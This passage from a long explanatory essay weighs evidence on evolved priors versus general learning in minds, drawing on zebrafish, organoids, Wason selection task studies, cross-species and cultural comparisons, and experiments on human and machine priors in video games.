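The researchers therefore kept other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing. The treatment lasted from 36 hours after fertilisation, before the visual system normally becomes active, until day six. The researchers then moved the fish to clean water in the dark and tested them at intervals.

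| Time since the drug was removed | Correct turns (median) |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 55% |
| About 2 hours | 75% |
| About 6 hours | 89% |
| About 24 hours | 93% |
| Normal fish | 96% |

Random turning would give 50%, so the fish were barely better than chance at first. Either the drug was wearing off or they were learning very quickly. The researchers recorded activity across the brains of three treated fish as they recovered. If the fish were learning, neurons should have responded to any movement at first and become selective later. Instead, neurons were selective for leftward or rightward motion as soon as they responded at all. Fish that had grown up normally and spent one hour in tricaine showed the same pattern. They recovered in about 45 minutes rather than 90, perhaps because the drug takes longer to clear after a long exposure.

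So this circuit can form without the fish seeing or moving, and without its neurons firing. But cells exposed to the drug could still leak small amounts of neurotransmitter and exchange other chemical signals, and Barabási and colleagues think these processes are probably essential. The treated fish also had hunched backs and never swam more than half as often as normal fish, so firing may matter for the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming.

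The result seems to contradict decades of experiments in which silencing part of the nervous system damaged its wiring. For example, *Embryonic motor activity and implications for regulating motoneuron axonal pathfinding in zebrafish* cites a study in which blocking activity in kittens' eyes prevented axons from sorting properly in the brain. Barabási and colleagues attribute many such findings to competition between neurons. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of a young animal, the open eye took over much of the visual cortex, but when they closed both eyes, the cortex stayed surprisingly normal. Silenced neurons may lose their connections only because active neurons outcompete them. On this view, the genome specifies a working default that activity can change.

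Zebrafish may depend on genetic instructions more than people do. *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum* says that genetically programmed wiring is more common in fish and amphibians than in mammals. Even in zebrafish, this wiring doesn't cover every skill, because a period in darkness as larvae made the fish worse at hunting long afterwards. Zebrafish may need practice to catch prey but not to keep still in a current, which is the same problem in every generation.

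### Firing patterns in brain organoids

Researchers can't raise a human fetus under anaesthetic, so the closest substitute is a brain organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. It has no eyes, ears or body, so it can receive information from the outside world only through the liquid it grows in.

In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of organoids on chips that could record from 1,024 points at once. The neurons fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons tended to fire in the same order each time. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data while preserving how often each neuron fired and how strong each burst was.

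Slices of cortex from newborn mice also produced these sequences. Mouse neurons that researchers had separated and regrown in a flat layer produced bursts but no sequences, which suggests that the sequences depend on how brain tissue assembles itself and not just on having neurons that fire.

Unlike the zebrafish experiment, this one doesn't separate the effects of genetic instructions from those of spontaneous activity. The organoids had been firing for months, and that activity could have shaped their connections. The preprint's abstract called the underlying architecture "innate", but in the published abstract van der Molen and colleagues call it only "preconfigured", which fits the evidence better.

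The repeated firing order in the organoid recordings could be knowledge about something, but it could also be an empty template. The recordings therefore don't show that the human brain comes preconfigured with instructions for dealing with the world, although UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced them as a sign of this. Van der Molen and colleagues mention studies of the hippocampus in which sequences that existed before an experience were later used to encode it. If the organoid sequences have a similar role, they would be part of the inference engine, because they would help with learning any subject.

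### Similar circuits across the cortex

A general inference engine would be easier to build from one kind of circuit that can do many jobs. The human cortex looks somewhat like this. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical*, review evidence that the same cell types recur, with much the same connections, in areas that do very different work and in different species of mammal. They think this may reflect a single underlying algorithm. Much of the wiring can be summarised in a few tables of which cell types connect to which, and these are small enough for the genome to encode.

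The cortex varies somewhat between areas. In mice, excitatory neurons use quite different genes in a visual area than in a movement area, although inhibitory neurons vary much less. Two areas with a similar layout may still compute different things, just as two computers with the same chips can run different programs.

Rewiring experiments test this more directly. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a study from 2000 in which researchers redirected ferrets' visual pathways to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests crude surgery may explain the weaker vision, but it could equally mean the auditory cortex has some inherited specialisation for sound.

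Barabási and colleagues interpret the ferret study as another case of competition. The surgeons had removed the relay that normally feeds the auditory cortex, so visual axons could grow in without competing inputs. The experiment therefore shows what the auditory cortex can become, but not that it starts without any bias towards sound. Ferrets are also born with their eyes closed, so retinal waves may have begun to train the rewired cortex before the animals saw anything.

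People who lose a sense provide similar evidence. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Cannell cites brain scans from 2011 in which they processed the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. Our ancestors didn't navigate by echo, so evolution can't have prepared that area specifically for echoes. But it may have prepared the area to work out where things are, which is useful for both echoes and sight.

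Byrnes points out that people who are blind from birth, and even people who are deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Yet by his rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. This suggests that the cortex can build general intelligence from very different inputs, although it could also mean that much of what people need is wired in before experience.

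### Why regions sit in the same places

The layout of the cortex is nearly the same in everyone. If any part could do any job, one might expect different people to use different parts for the same thing. Cannell concedes that the shared layout seems to strongly favour the many-modules view. Losing a region can also cause a specific, lasting problem, such as trouble recognising faces.

But the area for reading is also in a very similar place across people and writing systems. In people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds especially strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or some 250 generations, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection had almost no opportunity to build a reading module. A region's consistent position therefore doesn't prove that it evolved for its present function.

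A completely uniform cortex wouldn't explain why reading usually recruits the same patch in different people. A likely explanation is that reading requires fine visual detail from the centre of the gaze and good connections to language areas, which are usually on the left. If development puts those connections in the same places in every brain, learning to read will usually recruit the same patch.

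This explanation could also apply to older abilities. The monkeys that never saw faces still developed regions for hands and bodies in the usual places. They could have inherited the long-distance connections that determine where such regions form, and learned what hands and bodies look like. The reading area shows that we don't need to assume people evolved more specific preparation for faces, but it doesn't rule this out, because such preparation could have evolved over millions of years.

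### Byrnes's learning-from-scratch account

Byrnes argues that most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that it starts with no useful content and must learn all of it. In his model, the genome can still specify how these areas learn and which other areas they connect to. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has evolved circuits that supply drives, such as hunger, and reward signals that train the rest of the brain.

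When something rushes towards the teenage driver, for example, an inherited circuit can make her flinch. It can also make the experience unpleasant, and so prompt her cortex to learn what a brake pedal does and when to press it.

A brain that learns from scratch can still work differently from today's AI. Byrnes notes that people keep learning throughout their lives and plan with a model of the world, and that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. His view also doesn't require the cortex to be empty at birth, since retinal waves can count as training data and the visual cortex could start learning from them before the eyes open.

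The zebrafish result is compatible with this account. Fish have no layered cortex like ours, and one of the main areas the researchers recorded from was the tectum, the counterpart of our superior colliculus. The tectum is in the midbrain, part of the brainstem, where Byrnes expects inherited circuits. The organoids were more like the cortex, but they showed structured firing without any sign of knowledge about the world, so neither experiment found detailed inherited knowledge in a cortex.

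Some findings are harder for Byrnes to explain. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* cites a study in which researchers blocked spontaneous neural activity in developing mice, and cells in the visual cortex still had normal preferences for edges at particular angles. If cells acquire these preferences without sight or spontaneous activity, at least some of their tuning isn't learned. Byrnes could reply that this tuning is part of the cortex's architecture, much as the assumption about neighbouring pixels is part of a convolutional network's. That is reasonable for edges, which occur in almost every scene, but it would be much less convincing if someone found an untrained cortical circuit for faces or tools.

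### Did evolution mainly produce reward functions?

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist at Convergent Research, claims that evolution's main product was reward functions, the rules that determine which outcomes the brain treats as good or bad. If most of the cortex uses one learning procedure, much of the specific information in the genome could encode these rules. Even a short rule can have large effects. For example, an infant who finds faces rewarding to look at will collect thousands of hours of data about people. Patel made a similar argument about loss functions.

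The zebrafish are a problem for the broadest version of Marblestone's claim. Evolution gave them a circuit that already detects motion and steers the fish, while a reward function would only have indicated when they were steering well. The chicks' ability to recognise an object from new angles also depends on a bias about what they see, and wanting to recognise it would not be enough. The claim is more plausible for the human cortex than for brains in general, but even there evolution also had to produce the learning procedure.

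Whether rewards were the *main* product depends on the measure used. A mutation that adds neurons may take only a few bits of genetic information and still matter more than a long list of drives. Nobody has a complete list of the brain's reward functions to compare with the rest of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that Marblestone and Zador helped to write, proposes ways to identify these functions. Researchers could train artificial networks on different goals and see which ones come to resemble the brain, infer rewards from behaviour, or compare species. The paper describes many of the proposals it covers as being at an early stage.

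### Can the genome point at a learned concept?

Even if reward functions are important, the genome may be able to specify rewards only for fairly simple things. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it can't refer directly to concepts that people learn. For example, if natural selection favoured people who want their friends' respect, each person would still have to learn what respect is. The concept would then exist as a pattern of connections in that person's brain, and the genome can't specify in advance which connections those will be. Similarly, a programmer can't know which artificial neurons in an untrained network will come to represent respect.

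Sugar is much easier to reward because its receptors are on the tongue and their signals follow the same route in everyone. A rat's innate fear of fox odor could work similarly. Turner's argument implies that a desire for respect must develop through learning that starts from simpler rewards.

One reply to Turner's argument is that learned content forms in partly predictable places. The reading area and the face regions are in nearly the same places in everyone. Evolution has had enough time to use this for faces, perhaps by connecting the place where face regions usually form to circuits that control attention or emotion. This makes the argument weaker for broad categories like faces, but two people's concepts of respect probably don't match neuron for neuron.

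Byrnes's model suggests another reply, which accepts Turner's premise. An inherited circuit can respond to a crude cue that usually accompanies the right thing, and the learning areas can then attach value to whatever concept is active at that moment. Imprinting works roughly like this. A chick doesn't need an inherited picture of its mother, because in nature one of the first things it sees is almost always a hen.

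## Comparisons between species, between people and between cultures

If the human mind consists largely of evolved modules, people should reason well about problems their ancestors often faced and worse about other problems with the same logical form. Psychologists have tested this prediction mainly with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

### The Wason selection task

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose only the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. There is no need to turn over the 4, since the rule allows a consonant on the back. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first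 128 students Wason tested got this right, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

People do much better on some rules about what others are allowed to do. Suppose the cards describe four people at a table. One is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 22 and one is 16. The rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19. Most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

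*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among participants who gave one of the four standard answers, 19% answered correctly when the rule was abstract, 29% when it was an everyday factual rule and 64% when it concerned duties and permissions.

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained such differences by natural selection. Trading favours can only evolve if people can detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. She therefore proposed that people have an evolved system for reasoning about exchange. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that 65–80% of people detect violations of a rule when breaking it is cheating, compared with 5–30% when the rule only describes something. Familiarity doesn't explain the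 gap, because people do well with an unfamiliar rule that offers cassava root to anyone who gets a facial tattoo, and badly with rules about what they drink with their cereal.

Looking for cheaters sometimes requires different checks from testing a rule logically. Take the rule "if you pay, you may enter". A cheater enters without paying, so someone looking for cheaters should check the people who entered and the people who didn't pay. Testing the rule logically requires checking the people who paid and the people who stayed outside, to see whether anyone paid and didn't get in. Participants in these experiments looked for cheaters. However, other psychologists have found that people also do worse on such reversed rules in problems that have nothing to do with cheating.

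Cosmides and Tooby's main opponents think people have a more general ability to reason about permission. To test this, Cosmides and colleagues invented a tribe whose elders require people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle when they do a certain thing. They gave each version of the rule to 25 students.

| When people must wear the rock | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 80% |
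| Staying home at night | 52% |
| Taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Taking out the garbage, when this is dangerous and the rock protects them | 72% |

All of these rules are about permission, but students regard only going out at night as a benefit. The researchers attribute the last result to another evolved system, which deals with precautions. They also found that people stopped looking for violations that were accidental or didn't benefit the violator. These results count against a single, uniform ability to reason about permission, although the gap between going out and staying home comes from only seven students.

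The evidence that the system for detecting cheaters is innate is weaker. People show the same pattern in every culture where researchers have looked for it, including the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Children can detect cheaters at three or four, but by then they have had years of taking turns and arguing about what is fair. Brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about precautions, as the many-modules view predicts, but it can also impair learned skills, such as reading.

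### Explaining the results without cheaters

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, give an explanation based on how people understand language. They point out that participants in the letters and numbers task have to find out whether a rule is true, while those in the beer task have to find out who is breaking a rule that is in force.

On this account, people work out what a statement implies until they have found enough to make it worth saying, then choose the cards that test those implications. They take "If there is an A, there is a 7" to imply that some cards have both, so they choose the A and the 7. A rule can also be used to deny something. If someone proposes buying cheap champagne, a friend might reply, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive," meaning that there is no cheap real champagne. People who understand a rule as a denial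 like this should look for exceptions to it and so choose the right cards.

Sperber and colleagues used this idea to design easy versions of the task. In one, the prince of an imaginary country insists that it has no serious economic problems. Some participants had to check his claim that everyone of working age has a job, which amounts to denying that there is unemployment. Others had to check his claim that nobody over 65 has a job. Both groups read the same story and saw the same cards.

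| Problem | Correct when the rule was a denial | Correct in the comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who are virgins | 78% | 26% |
| Unmarried men who volunteer for childcare | 65% | 16% |
| Unemployment | 70% | 25% |
| A machine that prints letters and numbers | 57% | 5% |

The rule in the machine problem has no social content. In the easy version, the machine had been printing the wrong letter on the backs of some cards, and a man who had just repaired it claimed that it now worked. In the hard version, nothing had gone wrong and the possible error was harder to picture. Two other versions included either the earlier fault or the easier-to-picture error, but not both, and 38% of participants solved each. Each condition had only 17 to 27 people, but the differences are large and consistent.

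People can solve the selection task without a cheater to look for. This doesn't rule out a cheater-detection system, and Sperber and colleagues accept that understanding language could depend on specialised mechanisms. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that specialised systems take over before general comprehension can determine the answer. Sperber and Girotto (2002) rejected this in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* and maintained that psychologists had greatly overestimated the task's value for studying inference.

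The experiment with volcanic rock fits both accounts. People may check who went out without the rock because they are looking for cheaters, or because they can't see why anyone would care about a rule for staying home. The results on accidental violations are harder to explain on the relevance account, since the other party to an exchange loses just as much from an accidental violation as from cheating. But people might find deliberate violations more worth looking for.

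General learning could also produce the pattern. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises a longer version of the analysis of 228 experiments, in which people who got feedback over repeated attempts began to look for exceptions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* also covers the Wason task, and those models did not evolve to catch cheaters. However, they learned from text written by people, so they could have picked up an evolved human tendency from it.

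The Wason task therefore gives the many-modules view only modest support, but it does count against the idea that people's general inference engine is a set of logical rules that ignore content. A Bayesian engine would respond to content, because it would bring different priors to questions about beer and about vowels, and those priors could be evolved or learned.

### The general factor in test scores

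Differences between people seem at first to favour general reasoning as a source of intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests as different as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, or *g*, which typically accounts for around 40% of the differences in scores across a varied set of tests.

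Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general mechanism. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will then share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This would produce a strong general factor even if no single ability contributed to every test. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, which makes reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words.

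The general factor, *g*, only describes how people differ. An inference engine or evolved prior that was identical in everyone would contribute nothing to *g*, however powerful it was, just as having four wheels doesn't explain why some cars are faster than others. The general factor is therefore compatible with both Cannell's view of the mind and that of Cosmides and Tooby.

### General intelligence in other animals

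In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed evidence for a similar factor in other animals and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. In some studies, mice that learned one task quickly also tended to learn others quickly. But they warned that researchers still had to check whether the statistical factor measures general intelligence, especially in primates.

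Their preferred model of the mind combines two kinds of module. Primary modules develop automatically and have fixed content. Animals build secondary modules by learning and practising something until it becomes automatic, as an experienced driver does with braking. This makes evidence from adults harder to interpret, because a fast, specialised skill may come from either kind. Even if adults have a cheater-detection module, they could have built it during childhood.

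The journal published the review together with many critical commentaries. David Shuker and colleagues objected that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of the mind, so it doesn't reveal how the mind works or evolved. Franck Ramus argued that it could emerge from many separate abilities, each with its own survival advantage, in which case evolution never had to select for general intelligence itself. Test scores are also hard to interpret, because a calm or hungry mouse may do better on every test without being any cleverer.

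Some animals are clever in one area but not in another. *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* describes birds that are famous for using tools but did not understand, in tests of cooperation, that a partner could serve as a kind of tool. Their ability to reason about objects apparently doesn't extend to other crows. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* questions whether an animal's skills form a single intelligence. Still, the crows may have a general learning procedure but little practice working with partners.

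### Human brains as large primate brains

A new set of human modules might have left visible traces in the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated the number of neurons in the human brain by liquefying brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected in a primate brain of that size. Larger primate brains have proportionally more neurons, but larger rodent brains have more thinly spread neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion of them would weigh about 35 kilograms.

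Zador similarly finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental biological principle absent from a mouse's. He thinks language and reasoning may therefore have been fairly easy for evolution to add to what mammals already had.

These findings fit Worden's view that evolution mostly enlarged an existing design. But neuron counts don't show how the neurons connect, and a few kilobytes of new genetic information could have changed many connections without changing the count. More neurons don't guarantee more intelligence. By one count, the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about twice as many neurons as ours.

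Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi developed the argument from size in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They propose that people's memory, attention and learning can handle more information than those of other animals, and share it more widely. They argue that this general difference confounds the evidence for specifically human abilities. For example, a task meant to test for grammar also requires participants to remember a sequence, so an animal could fail because it can't remember enough.

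They also argue that a difference in degree can create a difference in kind. For example, a learner that can keep only two items in mind can learn that B follows A, but it can't learn a rule that depends on three items at once, however long it practises. A learner with slightly more memory can learn that rule and everything that builds on it.

If they are right, the main human innovation was a larger inference engine. That would support Cannell's and Byrnes's views and weaken the case for many new human modules. But it wouldn't show that the engine is free of evolved priors, because people could have inherited these from earlier primates along with the basic design. Human capacity is also hard to measure separately from what people have learned. For example, an adult who remembers a sequence by naming its items is using words learned from other people.

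### Young children and apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Some tests involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others were social, such as following somebody's gaze or copying a solution. *Trust and Cooperation* reports strong similarities between apes and children in dealing with space, objects and causes, but large differences in social understanding and cooperation.

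Tomasello's group proposed that people have an evolved specialisation for learning from others. The children's uneven results fit this better than a greater capacity for everything, which might have put them ahead on both kinds of test. However, a two-year-old's brain is still growing, so a general advantage might not yet have appeared on the physical tests.

The social tests also favoured the children because only they were tested by members of their own species. The children had already spent two and a half years with adults who pointed at things, talked to them and showed them how objects worked. The experiment therefore can't separate an evolved social prior from the effects of a human upbringing.

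Apes raised among people give some idea of the effect of upbringing. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) describes Kanzi, a bonobo who could carry out dozens of simple spoken commands, such as putting his ball on some pine needles. He performed about as well as a human toddler. A human environment can evidently bring out abilities that one wouldn't expect from wild bonobos, but nearly all children raised in one develop further than Kanzi did.

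### What stranded explorers did not know

Comparisons between human groups avoid much of this difficulty, because all people have nearly the same genome. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich uses the fate of lost European explorers to show that individual intelligence achieves little without local knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The crews stayed with the ships for more than a year and a half before setting out on foot, and all of them died. Inuit families living in the same region knew how to catch seals at breathing holes in the ice, build snow houses and burn seal fat for heat.

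Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they prepared it in ways that made it safer. The explorers skipped some of their preparation steps and grew weaker, even when they had plenty of nardoo to eat. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

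The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people, so neither evolved priors nor a better inference engine can explain why only one group could live there. The cases aren't perfect experiments, since Franklin had more than 100 men to feed in a place that normally supported small groups, and some were probably ill. But if a general inference engine could quickly work out how to live in a new environment, at least some of these men should have managed it.

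But a chimpanzee raised in an Inuit family would not learn to build a snow house, so people must also have something that chimpanzees lack. This could be more capacity, a specific tendency to copy others, or both.

### Learned ways of thinking

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that children learn imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds through contact with other people, much as they learn to read. In her view, people inherit more modest traits, including a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the general learning and memory abilities that other animals have.

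A new sign language provides some evidence that people's ability to reason about false beliefs depends partly on having a language in which to discuss them. Deaf people in Nicaragua began to develop the language in the 1970s, and the first signers had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first signers, by then adults, were worse than younger signers at predicting what a mistaken person would do. They improved as they began using more signs for mental states.

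The signers' difficulty counts against the view that an evolved system for understanding minds matures by itself, but it doesn't show that culture builds the whole ability. Such a system might need the experience that conversation supplies, just as animals' evolved visual systems need visual experience to develop normally.

Like Cannell, Heyes thinks the genome supplies a fairly general learner and little specific content. But she expects one person's learning to achieve much less without a community to learn from.

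### How quickly culture adds knowledge

The AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per person, while natural selection updates the genome once. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still keeps more than 100,000 updates per generation.

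The calculation treats an update to a brain and an update to a genome as equal, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better at adding information. If each preserved update is worth one bit and selection could add 600 bits per generation, as Hledík and colleagues calculated for one population, culture would be only about 200 times as fast as selection. Under Worden's much lower limit, it would be at least 100,000 times as fast. Pope's inputs are guesses, but his conclusion that culture is much faster would hold even if they were fairly far off.

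Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew suddenly without an equally sudden change in the brain. He thinks brains improved steadily, but the improvement mattered little until people could pass on substantial amounts of what they learned. After that, each generation could start from better material than the one before. He argues against the prediction that an AI system's abilities will make a similar leap during training. Unlike evolution, he says, AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning after each small change in design.

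Pope's account fits well with Cantlon and Piantadosi's. A gradual increase in capacity could have carried our ancestors past the point where knowledge began to accumulate. But Pope's calculation doesn't establish what got them there, and a specific change, such as a stronger tendency to copy, would fit it equally well.

### Did people evolve to follow instructions?

Kumar suggests that one specific change in human evolution was an inductive bias towards treating language as a guide to action. An adult can often do an unfamiliar task correctly on the first attempt after hearing or reading instructions, whereas macaques often need many trials to learn even a simple link between a signal and a response. Following instructions would have let people share survival skills quickly, so natural selection could have favoured it.

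His paper brings together several comparisons but contains no new experiments. In a study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied all of an adult's actions, including unnecessary ones, while chimpanzees skipped the unnecessary ones and pursued the goal directly. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and dog puppies follow it better than wolf puppies of a similar age, even wolves reared by people. So selection can apparently make a species more responsive to human signals.

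Copying an unnecessary action isn't the same as following a spoken instruction, however, and a dog that follows a pointing finger can't learn the rules of chess from an explanation. Kumar also compares evolution with the extra training that teaches a language model to follow instructions by giving it many examples of instructions and suitable responses. That comparison supports Heyes's view at least as much as Kumar's, because if a network can learn to follow instructions from examples, a child who hears instructions every day might learn to do so too.

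Kumar predicts that the bias will appear early in children and be rudimentary or absent in other animals. He also predicts that disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex while someone hears instructions will interfere with new tasks but spare familiar ones. These results would not show that the bias is innate, since toddlers have already had a lot of practice, and reading, which is learned, also depends on a particular part of the brain. Studying children in communities where adults rarely teach by explaining would be more informative. If those children could follow unfamiliar instructions as well as other children do as soon as they knew the words, practice would be a much less likely explanation.

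## Tasks on which people lose their priors and machines are given them

Species and societies differ in many ways at once, but with video games and puzzles, researchers can hide particular cues from people or build particular assumptions into a machine. If people learn new games quickly mainly because of what they already know, hiding the cues that this knowledge relies on should slow them to roughly the speed of a machine that starts with very little knowledge. Building the same knowledge into a machine should bring it to roughly human speed. If people learn quickly mostly because they have a better inference engine, both changes should have much smaller effects.

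### A video game with its cues hidden

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid the cues in a simple game. The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and asked people to finish quickly. In most versions, they changed how things looked but kept the rules and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody could play more than one.

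| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
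| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | Over 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Someone who sees a key and a door can guess what to do. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were plain blocks. Players still expected things that stood out from the background to be worth exploring, so they could try the blocks one by one. The decoys took away that help too. Players also expected things that look alike to behave alike, so after climbing one ladder they could recognise the others. These two general expectations helped more than knowing what keys and spikes are for. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to only about 3 minutes, as did reversing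 the controls.

The altered games might have been harder for people only because they were harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested an artificial agent that learns by trial and error and gets extra reward for curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which took the agent about 4 million inputs. Hiding what objects were, adding decoys or disguising the empty space made no significant difference. But when similar things no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many inputs. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in preference for visual similarity, so the agent also started with a prior.

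The check isn't conclusive, because clutter could strain a person's eyes and memory without affecting a program that takes in every pixel. Many players of the hardest version said they could finish only by memorising it. Many people gave up, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage players to finish. The average of 20 minutes therefore probably understates how hard the game was.

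Even so, people still needed far fewer inputs than the agent. In the smaller game, with its normal pictures, they needed about 3,000 inputs, which took just under a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, less than a sixtieth of what the agent needed for an easier game. The players still knew that things fall, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. That knowledge may explain the remaining gap, but so could a better learning procedure.

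The experiment doesn't show where the priors came from. Hiding a cue takes away the benefit of every prior that depends on it, whether the prior evolved or the player learned it. People must learn what keys do, since our distant ancestors had none, and an adult has had decades to learn that objects are worth investigating. Dubey and colleagues point out that children acquire these priors in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise particular objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. Early priors might matter more because later knowledge builds on them, but that would be true whether they evolved or babies learned them.

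Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much as the people did.

### An agent with a theory of games

Researchers have also given a machine some of the knowledge that people bring to games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 games. Objects appeared as blocks in random colours, so players couldn't tell what they were by looking. People still learned most of the games within several hundred actions, which fits Dubey and colleagues' finding that seeing separate objects matters more than knowing what they are.

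EMPA starts with a simple theory of how games work. Every object belongs to a type, and a type may stay still, move in a fixed way, wander, chase or flee. Objects affect each other only when they touch, and contact between the same two types always has the same effect, such as one object pushing or destroying the other. A game ends when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to work out which set of rules best explains what has happened so far. It explores by bringing together objects whose types haven't yet touched, and plans by simulating what would happen next.

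With ten types of object, this theory allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. Identifying one of them takes about 125 bits of information, so 125 observations would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining games. EMPA initially assigns every game the same probability, so much of its prior knowledge lies in which games the theory allows.

The researchers measured how efficiently each player learned:

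efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005 for efficiency. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two-thirds. A standard program that learns by trial and error with a neural network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, whereas the standard program needed 250,000 steps to win two and never won the rest.

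This is strong evidence that the right priors can make a machine learn about as fast as people, at least in games like these. But EMPA's priors fit these games unusually well. Its theory uses part of the programming language the games were written in, so it never has to learn a kind of rule that its designers hadn't provided for. It also receives a list of objects and their positions, while people have to pick the objects out of a picture. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in environments that match the theory less closely.

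EMPA's success also depended partly on how it explored and planned, not only on knowing what kinds of rules to expect. When the researchers replaced its exploration with largely random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed about as many games as the standard program. These procedures contain knowledge too, since a plan to make two types of object touch is useful only if contact matters. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people's own priors come from.

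### A puzzle that needs only core knowledge

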